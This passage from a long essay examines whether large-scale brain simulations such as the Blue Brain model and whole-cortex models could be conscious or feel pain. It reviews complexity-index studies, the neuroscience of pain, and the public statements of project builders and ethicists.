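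Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, then tested the index on a larger group that included healthy people and brain-injured patients who could communicate. A threshold of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious states without error. When they applied the threshold to 81 patients with disorders of consciousness, it correctly identified 94.7% of the minimally conscious patients. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, repeated the test in Moscow and found that 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above 0.31.

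It is much harder to say how often the test wrongly indicates consciousness in unresponsive patients. In the Moscow study, 4 of 11 patients who showed only reflexes scored above the threshold. They might have been conscious without being able to show it, or the test might have been wrong. The researchers had six-month outcomes for three of the four. One had improved to a minimally conscious state, and two had not changed.

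PCI doesn't rely on the patient's senses, so it looks like a good test for an isolated hemisphere, and Bauer and colleagues recommend trying it. In practice, though, stimulating epileptic cortex carries risks. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, raise the deeper objection that researchers set the threshold with the help of people's behaviour and reports, and an island of awareness has neither. They also doubt that a single number can capture consciousness, which seems to have several dimensions, such as a first-person perspective and a sense of being in the present.

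### PCI in animals and simulations

The index works much the same way in other mammals. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (2021) reports that the index fell sharply when rats were anaesthetised, and provides evidence that brief pauses in the neurons' firing prevented complex responses. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* (2023) used a variant of the index with no upper limit. Mice averaged 45.5 awake and 16.5 under anaesthesia, and signals between the cortex and the thalamus affected the score.

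Researchers can apply the same procedure to a simulation by injecting a pulse and recording the response. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* (2023) did this with a model of the whole human brain, varying spike-frequency adaptation, the tendency of neurons to become less responsive after firing. Neuromodulators reduce this adaptation in a waking brain. With little adaptation, the model showed wake-like activity and usually scored high. As adaptation increased, the score dropped sharply and slow waves appeared, presumably because the adapted neurons fell silent together and interrupted the spread of signals.

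*A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 60 simulations of each state. The researchers strengthened adaptation to imitate non-REM sleep. To imitate anaesthesia, they also either shortened the effect of excitatory synapses, as xenon and other drugs that block NMDA receptors do, or lengthened the effect of inhibitory synapses, as drugs like propofol do. Simulated wakefulness gave higher scores than simulated sleep or anaesthesia.

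*Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* (2025) fitted a separate model to each healthy person and patient in the study. The researchers stimulated each of 90 brain regions in every model and calculated another variant of PCI. The average was 130 for models of healthy people, 122 for minimally conscious patients and 116 for unresponsive patients. The differences were statistically significant, but scores varied so much within each group that a randomly chosen score from an unresponsive patient's model would be higher than one from a healthy person's model about a third of the time.

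### What would a high score from a simulation mean?

A high score is good evidence of consciousness in a brain-injured patient, but much weaker evidence in a simulation. The index measures a pattern of activity, and a model can have that pattern because somebody adjusted it to match. A computer that played back a waking person's recorded response after every pulse would score as high as the person did, but nobody would conclude that the recording was conscious. Fitted models, unlike recordings, can respond to pulses that nobody has tried on the person. Still, when a model fitted to a healthy person outscores one fitted to an unresponsive patient, the most natural explanation is that the fitting reproduced a difference between the two people.

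Another problem is that the threshold was set using people whose brains could all be conscious, to tell whether they were conscious at the time. For a simulation, we need to know whether it can be conscious at all. The whole-brain models that score high when "awake" are mean-field models, which don't simulate individual neurons, so their scores are better evidence that complex responses are easy to produce than that the models feel anything.

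A low score could also mislead. In *Playing Brains*, Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) consider whether PCI could be applied to DishBrain, a culture of about a million living neurons that learned to play the video game Pong. They think it has too few neurons to produce a differentiated response, and that nobody would know how to interpret a score, since even human infants score differently from adults on such tests. Bayne and colleagues similarly suggest that if organoids were conscious, their consciousness might involve quite different patterns of activity from ours.

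Defenders of bottom-up models can reasonably reply that the Blue Brain Project built its model from measurements of cells and synapses, not by fitting it to the responses of conscious animals. If such a model, without being tuned to do so, gave complex responses at the calcium level of a living brain and simple ones at the level of a laboratory slice, that would show it had reproduced some of the mechanism behind the difference between waking and sleeping cortex. The project's discovery of the calcium switch, which the team then confirmed in real slices, was a result of this kind.

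Invented numbers can illustrate how strongly such a result might count as evidence. Suppose we give a model a 1% chance of having the organisation that consciousness needs. If fitting the model guarantees a high score with or without that organisation, the score leaves the chance at 1%. If an unfitted model would score high 95% of the time with that organisation and 30% of the time without it, a high score raises the chance to about 3%. The 30% depends on how many unconscious networks would pass the test, and the simple whole-brain models suggest there may be many.

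Existing models are also poorly suited to the test. The Blue Brain model covers only one area of cortex, while PCI depends on how different areas respond to one another. The human-hemisphere model includes many areas, but its builders chose the strength of its long-range synapses to match human recordings, so a high score would partly reflect that fitting. The model of the whole mouse cortex might be the best choice. Experimenters could give the same pulses to the model and to living mice, awake and anaesthetised, and see which state the model's responses resembled. Even then, proponents of integrated information theory, which inspired the index, would not accept a high score from a program on an ordinary computer as evidence of consciousness.

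## Could a simulated cortex feel pain or pleasure?

Even if a simulated cortex were conscious, it could suffer only if something in it made some of its states feel bad. Researchers know more about what makes pain feel bad than about what makes pleasure feel good, because they can trace pain signals from the skin to the brain.

### From the skin to the cortex

Pain usually begins when heat, harmful chemicals or strong pressure excite receptors at the ends of thin nerve fibres. *Mechanisms for dysregulation of excitatory-inhibitory balance underlying allodynia* describes the next steps. C fibres, and to some extent Aδ fibres, carry these signals to the spinal cord, while Aβ fibres carry signals of harmless touch, such as the brush of clothing. Small circuits in the dorsal horn, at the back of the cord, filter the signals. Projection neurons then carry signals to the brain, firing faster for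 more intense pain. If inhibition in these circuits is too weak, a light touch can hurt.

The thalamus passes the signals on to the cortical area for touch, the insula, the cingulate cortex and parts of the prefrontal cortex. These areas also send signals back, as *Thalamic remodeling underlying below-level neuropathic pain following spinal cord injury* explains. Unlike vision, pain has no cortex of its own but relies on a network that extends from the cortex down to the brainstem, according to *Hierarchical predictive coding in distributed pain circuits*.

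Pain has a sensory side, which includes its location and strength, and an affective side, which is how unpleasant it feels. Experimenters explain the difference to volunteers by comparing pain to a radio, which can be loud without being unpleasant. *Temporal pain processing in the primary somatosensory cortex and anterior cingulate cortex* assigns the sensory side to the touch area and much of the affective side to the front of the cingulate. The insula seems to handle both. According to *Pain Perception and Modulation*, its rear part registers the intensity, location and type of pain, and its front part works with the prefrontal cortex on the emotional response.

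### Do particular cortical areas make pain unpleasant?

Studies of patients suggest that this division of labour is not strict. If it were, a model's capacity to suffer would depend largely on whether it included a working insula and cingulate.

Before epilepsy surgery, doctors sometimes implant electrodes in patients' brains and stimulate the cortex while the patients are awake to map what it does. Mazzola and colleagues (2012) analysed 4,160 such stimulations in 164 patients. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reports that only 60, or 1.4%, caused pain. All the painful sites were in the rear of the insula and the adjoining parietal operculum, a fold of cortex that covers the insula. Even there, only about one response in ten was painful. Stimulating the primary touch area or the cingulate never caused pain, although both respond to pain in brain scans.

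An electrical pulse only crudely imitates natural activity, so these areas might still contribute to pain in ways that a pulse cannot reproduce. The patients also had whole brains, so a pulse to the insula may have hurt because it activated the rest of the pain network. The result therefore does not show that the insula could produce pain alone.

People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia feel pain but do not seem to mind it. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* describes six patients who did not pull away from painful stimuli, did not react to threatening gestures, and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. A stroke had damaged the insula in all six. The condition suggests that the sensory side of pain can survive without the unpleasantness. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein,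 Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) reports that the damage often extended beyond the insula, and that nobody has replicated the finding that insular damage causes asymbolia.

Feinstein's team tested a 55-year-old man known as Roger. A viral infection at the age of 28 had destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate and all of his amygdala, another structure that many researchers connect with the emotional side of pain. The researchers put his hand in 0 °C water behind a curtain, without telling him whether it would be cold or warm. Roger kept his hand in for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. His pain rating reached the top of the scale in three of the four trials and stayed near zero in warm water. He rated the cold as both intense and extremely unpleasant, and his facial expressions and heart rate also showed a normal response to pain.

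Feinstein and colleagues conclude that these areas are not necessary for suffering and may instead help regulate it. Roger is a single patient, older than most of the men in the comparison group, and he still had much of the cortex next to the insula on the left side. Still, his case shows that a person can suffer without most of the regions that scans associate with suffering, so a model could not be dismissed just because it lacks an insula.

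### Feeling below the cortex

Roger's brainstem and thalamus were mostly intact, and some researchers think that feeling begins in structures like these. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) argues that a system in the upper brainstem is the basis of consciousness. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* explains that a central role in this system is played by the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that combines information from the senses and turns the animal towards objects. In Merker's account, emotions and motives enter the system in the form of feelings and influence what the animal does next.

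Merker's best-known evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cortex. He spent a week with five families whose children were between 10 months and 5 years old, recorded four hours of video, and read more than 26,000 emails in a group for parents and carers. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes his conclusion that the children are awake and respond to their surroundings in ways that doctors would ordinarily count as conscious. They smile and laugh when pleased, and cry or arch their backs when displeased.

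Animal research also suggests that feelings can arise without a cortex. Rats without a cortex still find electrical stimulation of deeper brain structures rewarding, according to *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp concluded that basic emotions such as fear and anger, along with hunger and thirst, arise below the cortex, which mainly restrains them.

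Those who think experience requires a cortex point out that the children usually keep some cortical tissue. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* shows a scan of a child with a remnant of the frontal lobe. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* says there is strong evidence that people need a cortex for experience, and objects that Merker relied on the movements of rats and children. A brain might produce crying or withdrawal without feeling anything. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, accepts that the midbrain keeps us awake but thinks that experience depends on the thalamus and cortex.

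The children's behaviour makes it hard to deny that the brainstem can organise what looks like pleasure and distress. It is less certain that they feel either. But both views about where feeling arises lead to similar conclusions about a simulated cortex. If feeling arises in the brainstem, a model of the cortex alone lacks its source. If it arises in the cortex, the model still lacks the signals from below the cortex that normally indicate something is wrong.

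### What makes a signal bad?

*Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025) treats pain as part of a control problem, in which the brain has to choose actions that protect the body while it is uncertain about the state of the body and the world. One simple model of how it learns to do this has two steps:

δ = r − V

V ← V + α · δ

Here r is the outcome, negative if harmful, V is the outcome the animal expected, δ is the error in its expectation, and α sets how fast it learns. Suppose a tone comes before a shock, with r = −1 and α = 0.5. V starts at 0, so the first shock produces an error of −1, and V falls to −0.5. The second shock is less surprising, and V falls to −0.75. If the tone then sounds without a shock, r is 0 and the error is +0.75. The outcome is better than the animal expected, which is one way to describe relief.

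In living brains, dopamine neurons seem to signal errors of this kind, at least for rewards. Other neuromodulators, such as serotonin and the body's own opioids, affect mood and how much pain hurts. Neuromodulators therefore change how active the cortex is and also help signal which events matter and whether they are good or bad.

The two-line program is obviously not in pain when r is negative, so a punishment signal is not enough for suffering. Adding a neuromodulator isn't enough either. *A Cognitive Architecture for the Implementation of Emotions in Computing Systems* (2016) describes a one-second simulation of the pathway from the substantia nigra, a source of dopamine in the midbrain. After 400 milliseconds the researchers triggered a release of dopamine, and firing in the simulated thalamus and motor cortex increased. They regarded this as a step towards emotion in computers. But nothing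 in the network responded to the dopamine as a reward, acted to get more of it or learned what had led to it.

### What the large models lack

The Blue Brain model covers the area for touch, where Mazzola and colleagues never caused pain. It receives only harmless stimuli, and it has no neuromodulators to signal a threat and no body to protect. If a researcher sent it the spikes that a pinprick produces in the thalamus, it might register something about the prick's location and intensity, which is the sensory side of pain, but it would still have nothing to make the prick unpleasant.

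The models of the whole mouse cortex and of a human hemisphere both include the insula and the cingulate, but neither gives these regions any pain signals as input. In the mouse model, these regions differ from the areas for vision or movement only in their cells and connections. Those connections might matter if pain signals arrived, since in an animal they help determine where such signals go.

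Unlike models of the cortex alone, CerebroSim includes neurons assigned to the brainstem, but Feng and colleagues use the same kind of generic circuit in every part of the brain. A real brainstem contains clusters of specialised cells, including those that release serotonin and dopamine, and circuits that control breathing and heart rate. CerebroSim's neurons only excite or inhibit other neurons, and they have no heart or lungs to control. Someone who accepts Merker's theory therefore has little reason to take CerebroSim more seriously than a model of the cortex alone, because the theory depends on what the brainstem does.

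### Simulations built to study pain

Some researchers simulate pain circuits, but mostly in the spinal cord and on a much smaller scale. *Spinal Dorsal Horn Network Model* (Medlock and Sekiguchi, 2022) describes a model with many of the dorsal horn's cell types. It receives input from Aβ, Aδ and C fibres, with firing rates matched to experiments. The modellers adjusted its synapses until its projection neurons responded realistically to increasing pressure. In a living animal these neurons would send signals to the brain, but in the model their spikes are the final output.

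Other models are even smaller. *Surround Inhibition Mediates Pain Relief by Low Amplitude Spinal Cord Stimulation* uses units of three neurons, each with four compartments, to study how electrical stimulation relieves pain. The researchers gave the model spike rates recorded from injured nerves, so its input resembles the kind of signal that causes chronic pain in people. *Developing a 3-D computational model of neurons in the central amygdala* models cells in a region that can increase or reduce pain. It combines the cells' firing rates into one number for the strength of the pain signal.

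So the models with realistic pain signals don't include a brain, and the large cortical models don't include pain signals. The dorsal horn model runs in NetPyNE, a program for building networks of neurons. *Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE* (Borges, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the 31,000-neuron Blue Brain column rebuilt in the same program. With some work, a team could soon connect simulated pain fibres to a simulated spinal cord, thalamus and patch of cortex.

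This would be the first large simulation to include most of the early pathway for pain, and it would deserve more attention than a bigger network driven by noise. But the only part of the cortex it simulated would be the touch area, and it would still lack an insula, a brainstem and any means of escape. It would probably represent the strength of a painful stimulus without anything to make that stimulus matter.

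### Simulated seizures

Modellers also simulate disease. The Allen Institute says scientists could use the mouse-cortex model to study Alzheimer's disease, epilepsy and the spread of seizures. Deliberately causing a seizure in a mouse raises a welfare concern, so we can ask whether a simulated seizure does too.

A seizure often begins in a small part of the brain and spreads. If it spreads far enough, the person loses consciousness and has convulsions, as W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* explains. Many people notice strange, sometimes frightening sensations just before this happens, and they may suffer afterwards from injuries, confusion and the fear of another seizure. But the most dramatic brain activity usually occurs while they are unconscious and feel nothing.

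The Blue Brain model's network-wide bursts most closely resemble this last stage. If the model had experiences at rest, a burst might interrupt them rather than cause pain. A small seizure is a harder case, because most of the brain keeps working and the person can feel what is happening. Researchers who study how seizures spread would also have to simulate this early stage. But what the person feels depends on a brain that already produces experiences. A model probably has no experiences, so a local burst in it gives little reason for concern.

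The "epilepsy" run of CerebroSim doesn't seem to contain a seizure. Feng and colleagues aimed to reproduce the resting activity of an epileptic brain. Their plot shows clustered firing, with inhibitory neurons following the excitatory ones less closely than in the normal network. People with epilepsy generally feel no pain from the way their neurons fire between seizures.

Removing neurons from a model to simulate Alzheimer's disease need not cause pain, even though it may look like an injury. Brain tissue has no pain receptors, which is why surgeons can stimulate and cut the cortex of awake patients. Dementia is distressing because people lose memories and abilities, and present cortical models have neither.

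### Could a simulation be unpleasant by accident?

Pain doesn't always need a painful stimulus. People can feel pain in an amputated limb, and *Mathematical models for pain* (2020) lists a model in which spontaneous firing in pain nerves causes this. Feinstein and colleagues note that damage to the rear of the insula and the nearby operculum can cause severe, lasting pain. A sceptic could therefore object that a simulated cortex driven by noise might feel pain too.

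*Highly synchronized cortical circuit dynamics mediate spontaneous pain in mice* makes the objection more specific. After researchers compressed the root of the nerve that serves the face, mice groomed their faces excessively, grimaced and squinted, even when nobody touched them. The researchers traced this spontaneous pain to strong, highly synchronised activity in the primary touch area. The Blue Brain model represents the same area in rats and can produce highly synchronised bursts.

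But in mice this area works as part of a larger system. In *Deconstruction of a spino-brain-spinal cord circuit drives chronic mechanical pain*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) traced a loop from the spinal cord through the thalamus to the touch area, then through the midbrain and lower brainstem back to the spinal cord. Silencing any part of the loop restored normal sensitivity in mice with chronic pain, and hardly affected how healthy mice responded to painful stimuli. The cortex could keep the pain going only with the rest of the loop, which the Blue Brain model lacks. However, Wang's team measured how easily touch made the mice react, not how bad they felt.

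A false alarm also differs from a random signal. A faulty smoke detector can give a false alarm because people already take its sound to mean fire. Similarly, phantom pain and pain after brain damage occur in brains where some patterns of activity already mean injury. In a network with random connections and no history, no pattern has acquired that meaning, so noise cannot cause a false alarm of injury.

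This reply assumes that activity feels bad because of its role in the system. Some patterns might instead be unpleasant in themselves, whatever they are connected to. A random network could then produce them by chance, but it could equally produce pleasant ones, and nobody can currently tell them apart. This possibility is hard to rule out, but no evidence favours it over the simpler explanation that the network feels nothing.

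Researchers could look for such evidence in people by searching for a pattern of brain activity that accompanies unpleasantness whatever its cause, and is absent in people who feel pain without minding it. Roger's case suggests that the most obvious candidate, activity in the insula and cingulate, is not that pattern. If researchers found a better candidate, they could look for it in the models.

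Another test could use patients whose pain began with damage to the insula. Where it was safe, doctors could temporarily block the signals between the thalamus and the remaining cortex and ask whether the pain continued. If it did, the cortex would depend less on other brain regions to produce suffering than most current evidence suggests, and models of the cortex alone should be studied more closely. If the pain stopped, a simulated cortex on its own would be even less likely to feel pain without being designed to.

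## What have the projects, their ethicists and their critics said?

Brain modellers have talked publicly about conscious machines since the early days of the Blue Brain Project, usually because an interviewer asked. Ethicists who worked alongside them mostly examined whether a simulation could be conscious, and gave much less attention to what people would owe one that was.

### What the builders have told the public

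In 2008 the Blue Brain Project had simulated one column of about 10,000 neurons. In an interview for Lehrer's *Out of the Blue* (2008), Henry Markram said that a brain built in the right way would do everything. Asked whether this included self-consciousness, he replied, "When I say everything, I mean everything." He expected the computer to talk within ten years. He also hoped to have a model of a complete rat brain in about two years and to install it in a robot rat, whose sensations would reshape the model's connections.

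The robot matters more for welfare than the remark about self-consciousness. Birch thinks we should treat a complete mouse emulation as a candidate for sentience if it moves about and behaves like a mouse, and Markram planned something fairly close. He never built it, and the Human Brain Project's virtual mouse of 2015 fell well short of what he had described.

By 2010 Markram was more careful. In *The Man Who Builds Brains* (Kushner, 2010), he describes how the simulated column had begun to produce gamma oscillations, rhythms of 40 to 80 cycles per second, although nobody had programmed them. According to a well-known theory, these rhythms bind separate perceptions together and so form the basis of consciousness. Markram nevertheless did not think that Blue Brain was conscious. He gave no reason, but a good one is that a small circuit can produce the rhythm without having any perceptions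 to bind, even though the rhythm, like ignition, may accompany consciousness in a whole brain.

He also compared the appearance of consciousness to a liquid turning into a gas, or a machine that runs fast enough and suddenly flies. He hoped the project might find out how much detail a model needs before it "takes off". This assumes that consciousness appears at some threshold as a model becomes more realistic, and that researchers would notice when it did. The second assumption is weaker, because there is no agreed sign of consciousness in a network that cannot report anything. Researchers who looked for the threshold by adding detail could cross it without knowing, and would then be experimenting on a conscious system.

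Markram did have moral scruples about his methods, and told Kushner that he had chosen rodents partly because he did not want to sacrifice a lot of cats or primates. In 2012 he wrote *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* for Scientific American to promote the planned Human Brain Project. In a short passage on ethics, he asks whether it would be responsible to build a virtual brain with more cortical columns than a human one, or with humanlike intelligence and vast calculating power. These questions are about how powerful a machine should be and don't address how people should treat it. He also recommends simulation as an alternative to breeding mice with disabled genes, which is slow, expensive and ethically contentious.

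Albert Gjedde, a former director of the McConnell Brain Imaging Centre in Montreal, asked Markram at a conference soon after the Human Brain Project began whether he would be allowed to turn off a simulated brain that had become conscious. According to The McGill Daily's *Simulating the human brain*, Markram replied that the rights of a future simulation were "a topic in the ethics part" of the project. He also said that simulations would remain billions of times simpler than biology in the near term, and that capturing all the detail would take about 100 years.

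Gjedde's question concerns death rather than pain, and the two are easier to separate in a program than in an animal. Since researchers can resume a saved simulation, switching it off need not end its existence. If the simulation were suffering, leaving it on would be worse than switching it off.

In a 2015 interview, published as *Richard Walker, Human Brain Project* (Greguric 2017), the project's spokesman Richard Walker was confident that its models would reproduce the neural states that go with consciousness in people and animals, such as synchrony between distant brain areas. He did not know how anyone could test whether this would make the models conscious, and thought the public would have to judge. His confidence was reasonable, since even simple whole-brain models can imitate some signatures of waking activity. But because such simple models can imitate them, the signatures would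 do little to help the public judge whether a model is conscious.

Steve Furber, who built the SpiNNaker machine, was equally unsure whether a sufficiently accurate and detailed model of the cortex would become conscious, or whether consciousness needs some other biological "magic". "We don't know," he says in the University of Manchester's *Will Manchester supercomputer reveal insights into mysteries of the brain?* (2022). He also points out that researchers can now model the basic cortical microcircuit without fully understanding what it does. Modellers could therefore reproduce something important without recognising it, but only if the model included the relevant details.

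The Blue Brain Project's *FAQ*, which dates from 2022 or later, is more defensive. It states that simulating consciousness is not the project's goal "and never has been", and that the media have often focused on the subject. The media did exaggerate, but Markram himself had told interviewers that the finished brain would be self-conscious and that the project might discover what consciousness requires. A project can also cause suffering without aiming to.

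The same answer covers two possibilities. If consciousness depends on every interaction between atoms, nobody will be able to simulate it for decades or even centuries. If it depends only on the basic interactions between neurons, a model might begin to show something that looks like consciousness, but simulating consciousness is "not the same as consciousness itself". The first possibility would put the problem off. In the second case, the argument depends entirely on the quoted claim, which is Searle's position stated as if it were settled. If functionalists are right, a model that reproduced the relevant interactions would be conscious, and the project's reasoning would do nothing to prevent harm to it.

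### The ethics programme

In his reply to Gjedde, Markram passed the question to people whose job was to consider it. The Human Brain Project had more than 100 partner organisations and a core budget of over €400 million, according to *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy*. *Beyond Research Ethics*, written by members of the ethics team, says that one of the project's 12 subprojects dealt with society and ethics. This subproject had four parts: anticipating the effects of the research, philosophical reflection, public engagement, and helping the project's scientists manage ethical issues.

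The subproject followed an approach called responsible research and innovation, in which ethicists and the public try to influence research while it is under way instead of judging the results afterwards. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics*, by researchers who took part in this work, lists "the possibility of conscious machines" and animal experiments among the project's sensitive topics. So the ethicists knew about the issue, but it does not seem to have been a priority. Walker told Greguric that the project had so far discussed two crucial ethical issues, the privacy of patients' data and the military use of civilian research ("dual use"). He expected the effect on jobs to be the third.

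That order of priorities made sense at the time. The project planned to use hospital records within a few years, while its best model of cortex had about 30,000 neurons and lacked most of the features that matter in theories of consciousness. The question of whether a simulation could be conscious would have become more pressing if the project had kept to its original plan to simulate a human brain, but it did not.

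In 2014 many neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project, in a dispute about science, money and management. Critics also complained that its goals were vague compared with those of the Human Genome Project. The project then changed its leadership, and in 2016, according to the Blue Brain Project, it spread money meant for brain simulation more widely among neuroscience groups. Its main purpose became providing databases, software and computing for brain research. These changes had nothing to do with ethics, but they made the question that Markram had passed to the ethicists much less urgent.

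Ethicists paid by the project may not have been free to question its foundations. Meirom, Shavit and colleagues discuss this problem for large scientific projects in general in *Go Big or Go Home*. The Human Genome Project set aside 3%, and later 5%, of its research funds to study ethical, legal and social issues. Critics have called researchers funded this way yes-men who avoid basic questions and provide an appearance of oversight. Meirom and colleagues accept that such researchers depend on the projects but think the arrangement is worthwhile, because ethicists who work beside scientists can raise a problem before it does damage.

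Some of the Human Brain Project's own philosophers publicly doubted that anyone could achieve its best-known goal. But their doubts were mostly about feasibility, and an ethicist who argues that a simulated human brain is impossible, or could never be conscious, has less reason to ask how people should treat one.

### The experienced brain

Kathinka Evers, a philosopher at Uppsala University who led the project's ethics work, and the neuroscientist Yadin Dudai set out their doubts in *Neuron* in 2014. Medical Xpress' *Brain simulation raises questions* (2014) summarises their article. Their main argument is that a brain is the product of everything its owner has lived through, in a body and among other people. A realistic simulation would have to reproduce this "experienced brain", and so would need to include interaction with a body and a social world. Evers called this "a daunting task".

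This is a strong objection to the claim that a network built from average measurements could stand in for a particular person's brain, but it is weaker as an argument about welfare. A simulation without a history would be a poor model of an adult human, yet a newborn baby has hardly any social history and can still feel pain. To rule out feeling, Evers and Dudai would also need to assume that experience itself depends on interaction with the world, and the experiences of paralysed patients and dreamers suggest that at least ongoing interaction is unnecessary.

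Segerdahl, a philosopher at the same research centre, asked on its ethics blog whether researchers would have created consciousness if they did manage to simulate an experienced brain in constant interaction with a body and a society. He left the question open. It matters because each step that helped a simulation meet Evers and Dudai's requirements would also make it a more serious candidate for moral concern.

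Evers and Dudai argue that a computer can never be conscious if consciousness comes from certain kinds of organisation or function in biological matter, but that it might be if organisation alone is enough. They regard the second possibility as very hypothetical. These two options leave out at least one important view, integrated information theory, on which the obstacle to consciousness in ordinary computers is their design rather than their material. The second option also doesn't specify which organisation matters, and a functionalist would have to.

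### Simulating the correlates of consciousness

Michele Farisco, a philosopher in the same group, went further in 2015 and argued that a simulation of the whole brain was "hardly conceivable". Modellers try to take the brain apart into components and rebuild it, he said, but its parts affect each other in non-linear ways and change as they interact. He added that "the brain" does not exist, only billions of different brains, so a general model would miss what is specific to any patient.

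Neither point rules out a simulation having feelings. Weather is also non-linear, yet forecasters can usefully simulate it a few days ahead without tracking every molecule. A general model may not help much in treating a particular patient, but it does not have to match any one individual to have experiences.

Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers (2018), in *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness*, develop a more careful position. They distinguish a "token" simulation, which copies one real object, from a "type" simulation, which captures a typical one. They accept that a type simulation of the brain would be an important achievement, and that simulating consciousness seems possible in principle. Their argument about what present methods could achieve runs as follows:

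1. Scientists have no agreed definition of consciousness, so in practice they study its neural correlates, the brain activity that goes with being conscious or with being conscious of something in particular.
2. Modellers can simulate such correlates, and have already done so for some of them.
3. A correlate does not explain consciousness. Dualists, who think that mind and brain are different in nature, can accept the same correlations as everyone else.
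4. So what modellers can plausibly simulate is the brain activity related to consciousness, "not consciousness as such".

The conclusion is a useful warning against calling a model conscious because it shows the right pattern. But a system with a neural correlate of consciousness could be conscious even if the correlate doesn't explain consciousness. Farisco and colleagues themselves quote Chalmers's definition of a neural correlate as a minimal system whose states are sufficient, under certain conditions, for the corresponding conscious states. Whether a simulated correlate would also be sufficient depends on whether a program can meet those conditions, the point long disputed in debates about functionalism.

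Farisco and colleagues support the third step with evidence from patients. One patient who seemed entirely unresponsive showed brain activity like that of healthy volunteers on a test that many visibly conscious patients failed. They infer that consciousness is too complex to reduce to its correlates. A simpler reading is that the test is unreliable. The unresponsive patient may have been conscious but unable to show it, and the others may have been unable to do the task.

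A second argument concerns what a network's activity represents. Citing the neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz, they note that most network models turn inputs into outputs that "may represent anything". Nothing in the numbers ties them to sight rather than sound. This argument fits the resting simulations well, since their input is noise, but it fits less well for a network that learns through a simulated body, where signals from the eye and the ear would have different patterns and different consequences.

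Farisco and colleagues also discuss theories on which consciousness is a kind of simulation. Merker holds that the midbrain models the body moving through its surroundings, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger holds that the brain builds a model of the world and the self so convincing that we do not notice it is a model. On such views, a simulation of a conscious brain simulates a system that itself simulates. Farisco and colleagues treat this as a complication, but it could also support the view that a simulation can be conscious. If consciousness consists of modelling a body in a world, a program that did the same modelling might really be conscious, just as a program that simulates addition really adds. Present cortical simulations do not model a body or a world, so this argument gives no reason to worry about them.

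Farisco and colleagues propose using simulations to help patients in a coma, a vegetative state or a minimally conscious state. Doctors could try out drugs on the model, predict how a patient will do, and reduce the need for ethically difficult research on people who can't consent. One advantage they list is that there is "no limit on the number of manipulations we can perform". That is an advantage only if the model feels nothing. Their distinction between the correlates of consciousness and consciousness itself would justify assuming so if it were secure, but for present models, the functions they lack are a better justification.

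### Persons, consent and the price of big science

The philosopher Daniel Lim, who was outside the modelling teams, raised moral status directly in 2014 when he discussed the Human Brain Project in terms of personhood. The project's researchers cite him on the possibility of conscious machines. Philosophers usually reserve the word "person" for beings with capacities such as self-awareness and reason. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a simulated human brain is a person, but personhood is a poor test for existing models. A rat is not a person in this sense but can still be in pain, so showing that a simulated piece of rat cortex is not a person would not settle whether it can suffer.

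The most direct argument for giving rights to a simulated human appears in the McGill Daily. Its reporter writes that most philosophers of mind think a sufficiently advanced simulation of the brain could have all the experiences of a real one. A simulated human brain would then be human for all practical purposes, so experimenting on it without its consent would be wrong, as it is with any human. That restriction would defeat the purpose of building the simulation.

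Many philosophers and neuroscientists dispute the first premise, so it is less secure than the reporter suggests. More importantly, the words "sufficiently advanced" exclude existing models, none of which could understand a request for consent. Consent is also the wrong standard for them. In research on laboratory mice, reviewers weigh the harm to the animals against the value of the research and require scientists to limit that harm, without asking for the animals' consent. If a simulated cortex ever deserved protection, similar rules would suit it much better than a consent requirement.

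The reporter also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the model being human. Scientists once cut open live animals because they thought that animals could not feel pain or that their pain did not matter. With simulations, people can consider a group's rights before mistreating it. This history is a good reason to distrust confident denials, but we can't tell from it which new systems resemble the animals and which resemble ordinary machines.

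Bioethicists have also raised other concerns about the project. In *Ethical Challenges of Simulation-Driven Big Neuroscience* (2016), Christen, Biller-Andorno and colleagues examine what happens when neuroscience moves from small groups to large consortia organised around computers. They ask what justifies such projects and how simulation changes the way researchers work together and produce knowledge. One of them, the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu, also sat on the project's ethics committee, according to Greguric. On their approach, the ethical risks are wasted public money and distorted research. These risks don't depend on whether a simulation can feel, so studying them can't settle whether its welfare is a concern.

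### The reply that the models are too crude

Many neuroscientists think the question is premature. In the book excerpt published by Scientific American, Sebastian Seung wrote that the supposed mouse and cat brain simulations were "not even in the ballpark yet". Besides a wiring diagram, he wanted models to include the growth and loss of connections, without which a simulated person could not store new memories. He also warned that neurons may affect each other through chemicals that leak out of synapses and drift to distant cells, which no wiring diagram would show. At the Montreal conference, Alan Evans, whose team helped make a detailed three-dimensional map of a human brain, said that computers were a long way from reproducing the brain "at the level of consciousness". Thomas Nowotny made a similar point in Tangermann's article when he distinguished a simulation as large as a brain from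 a simulation of the brain.

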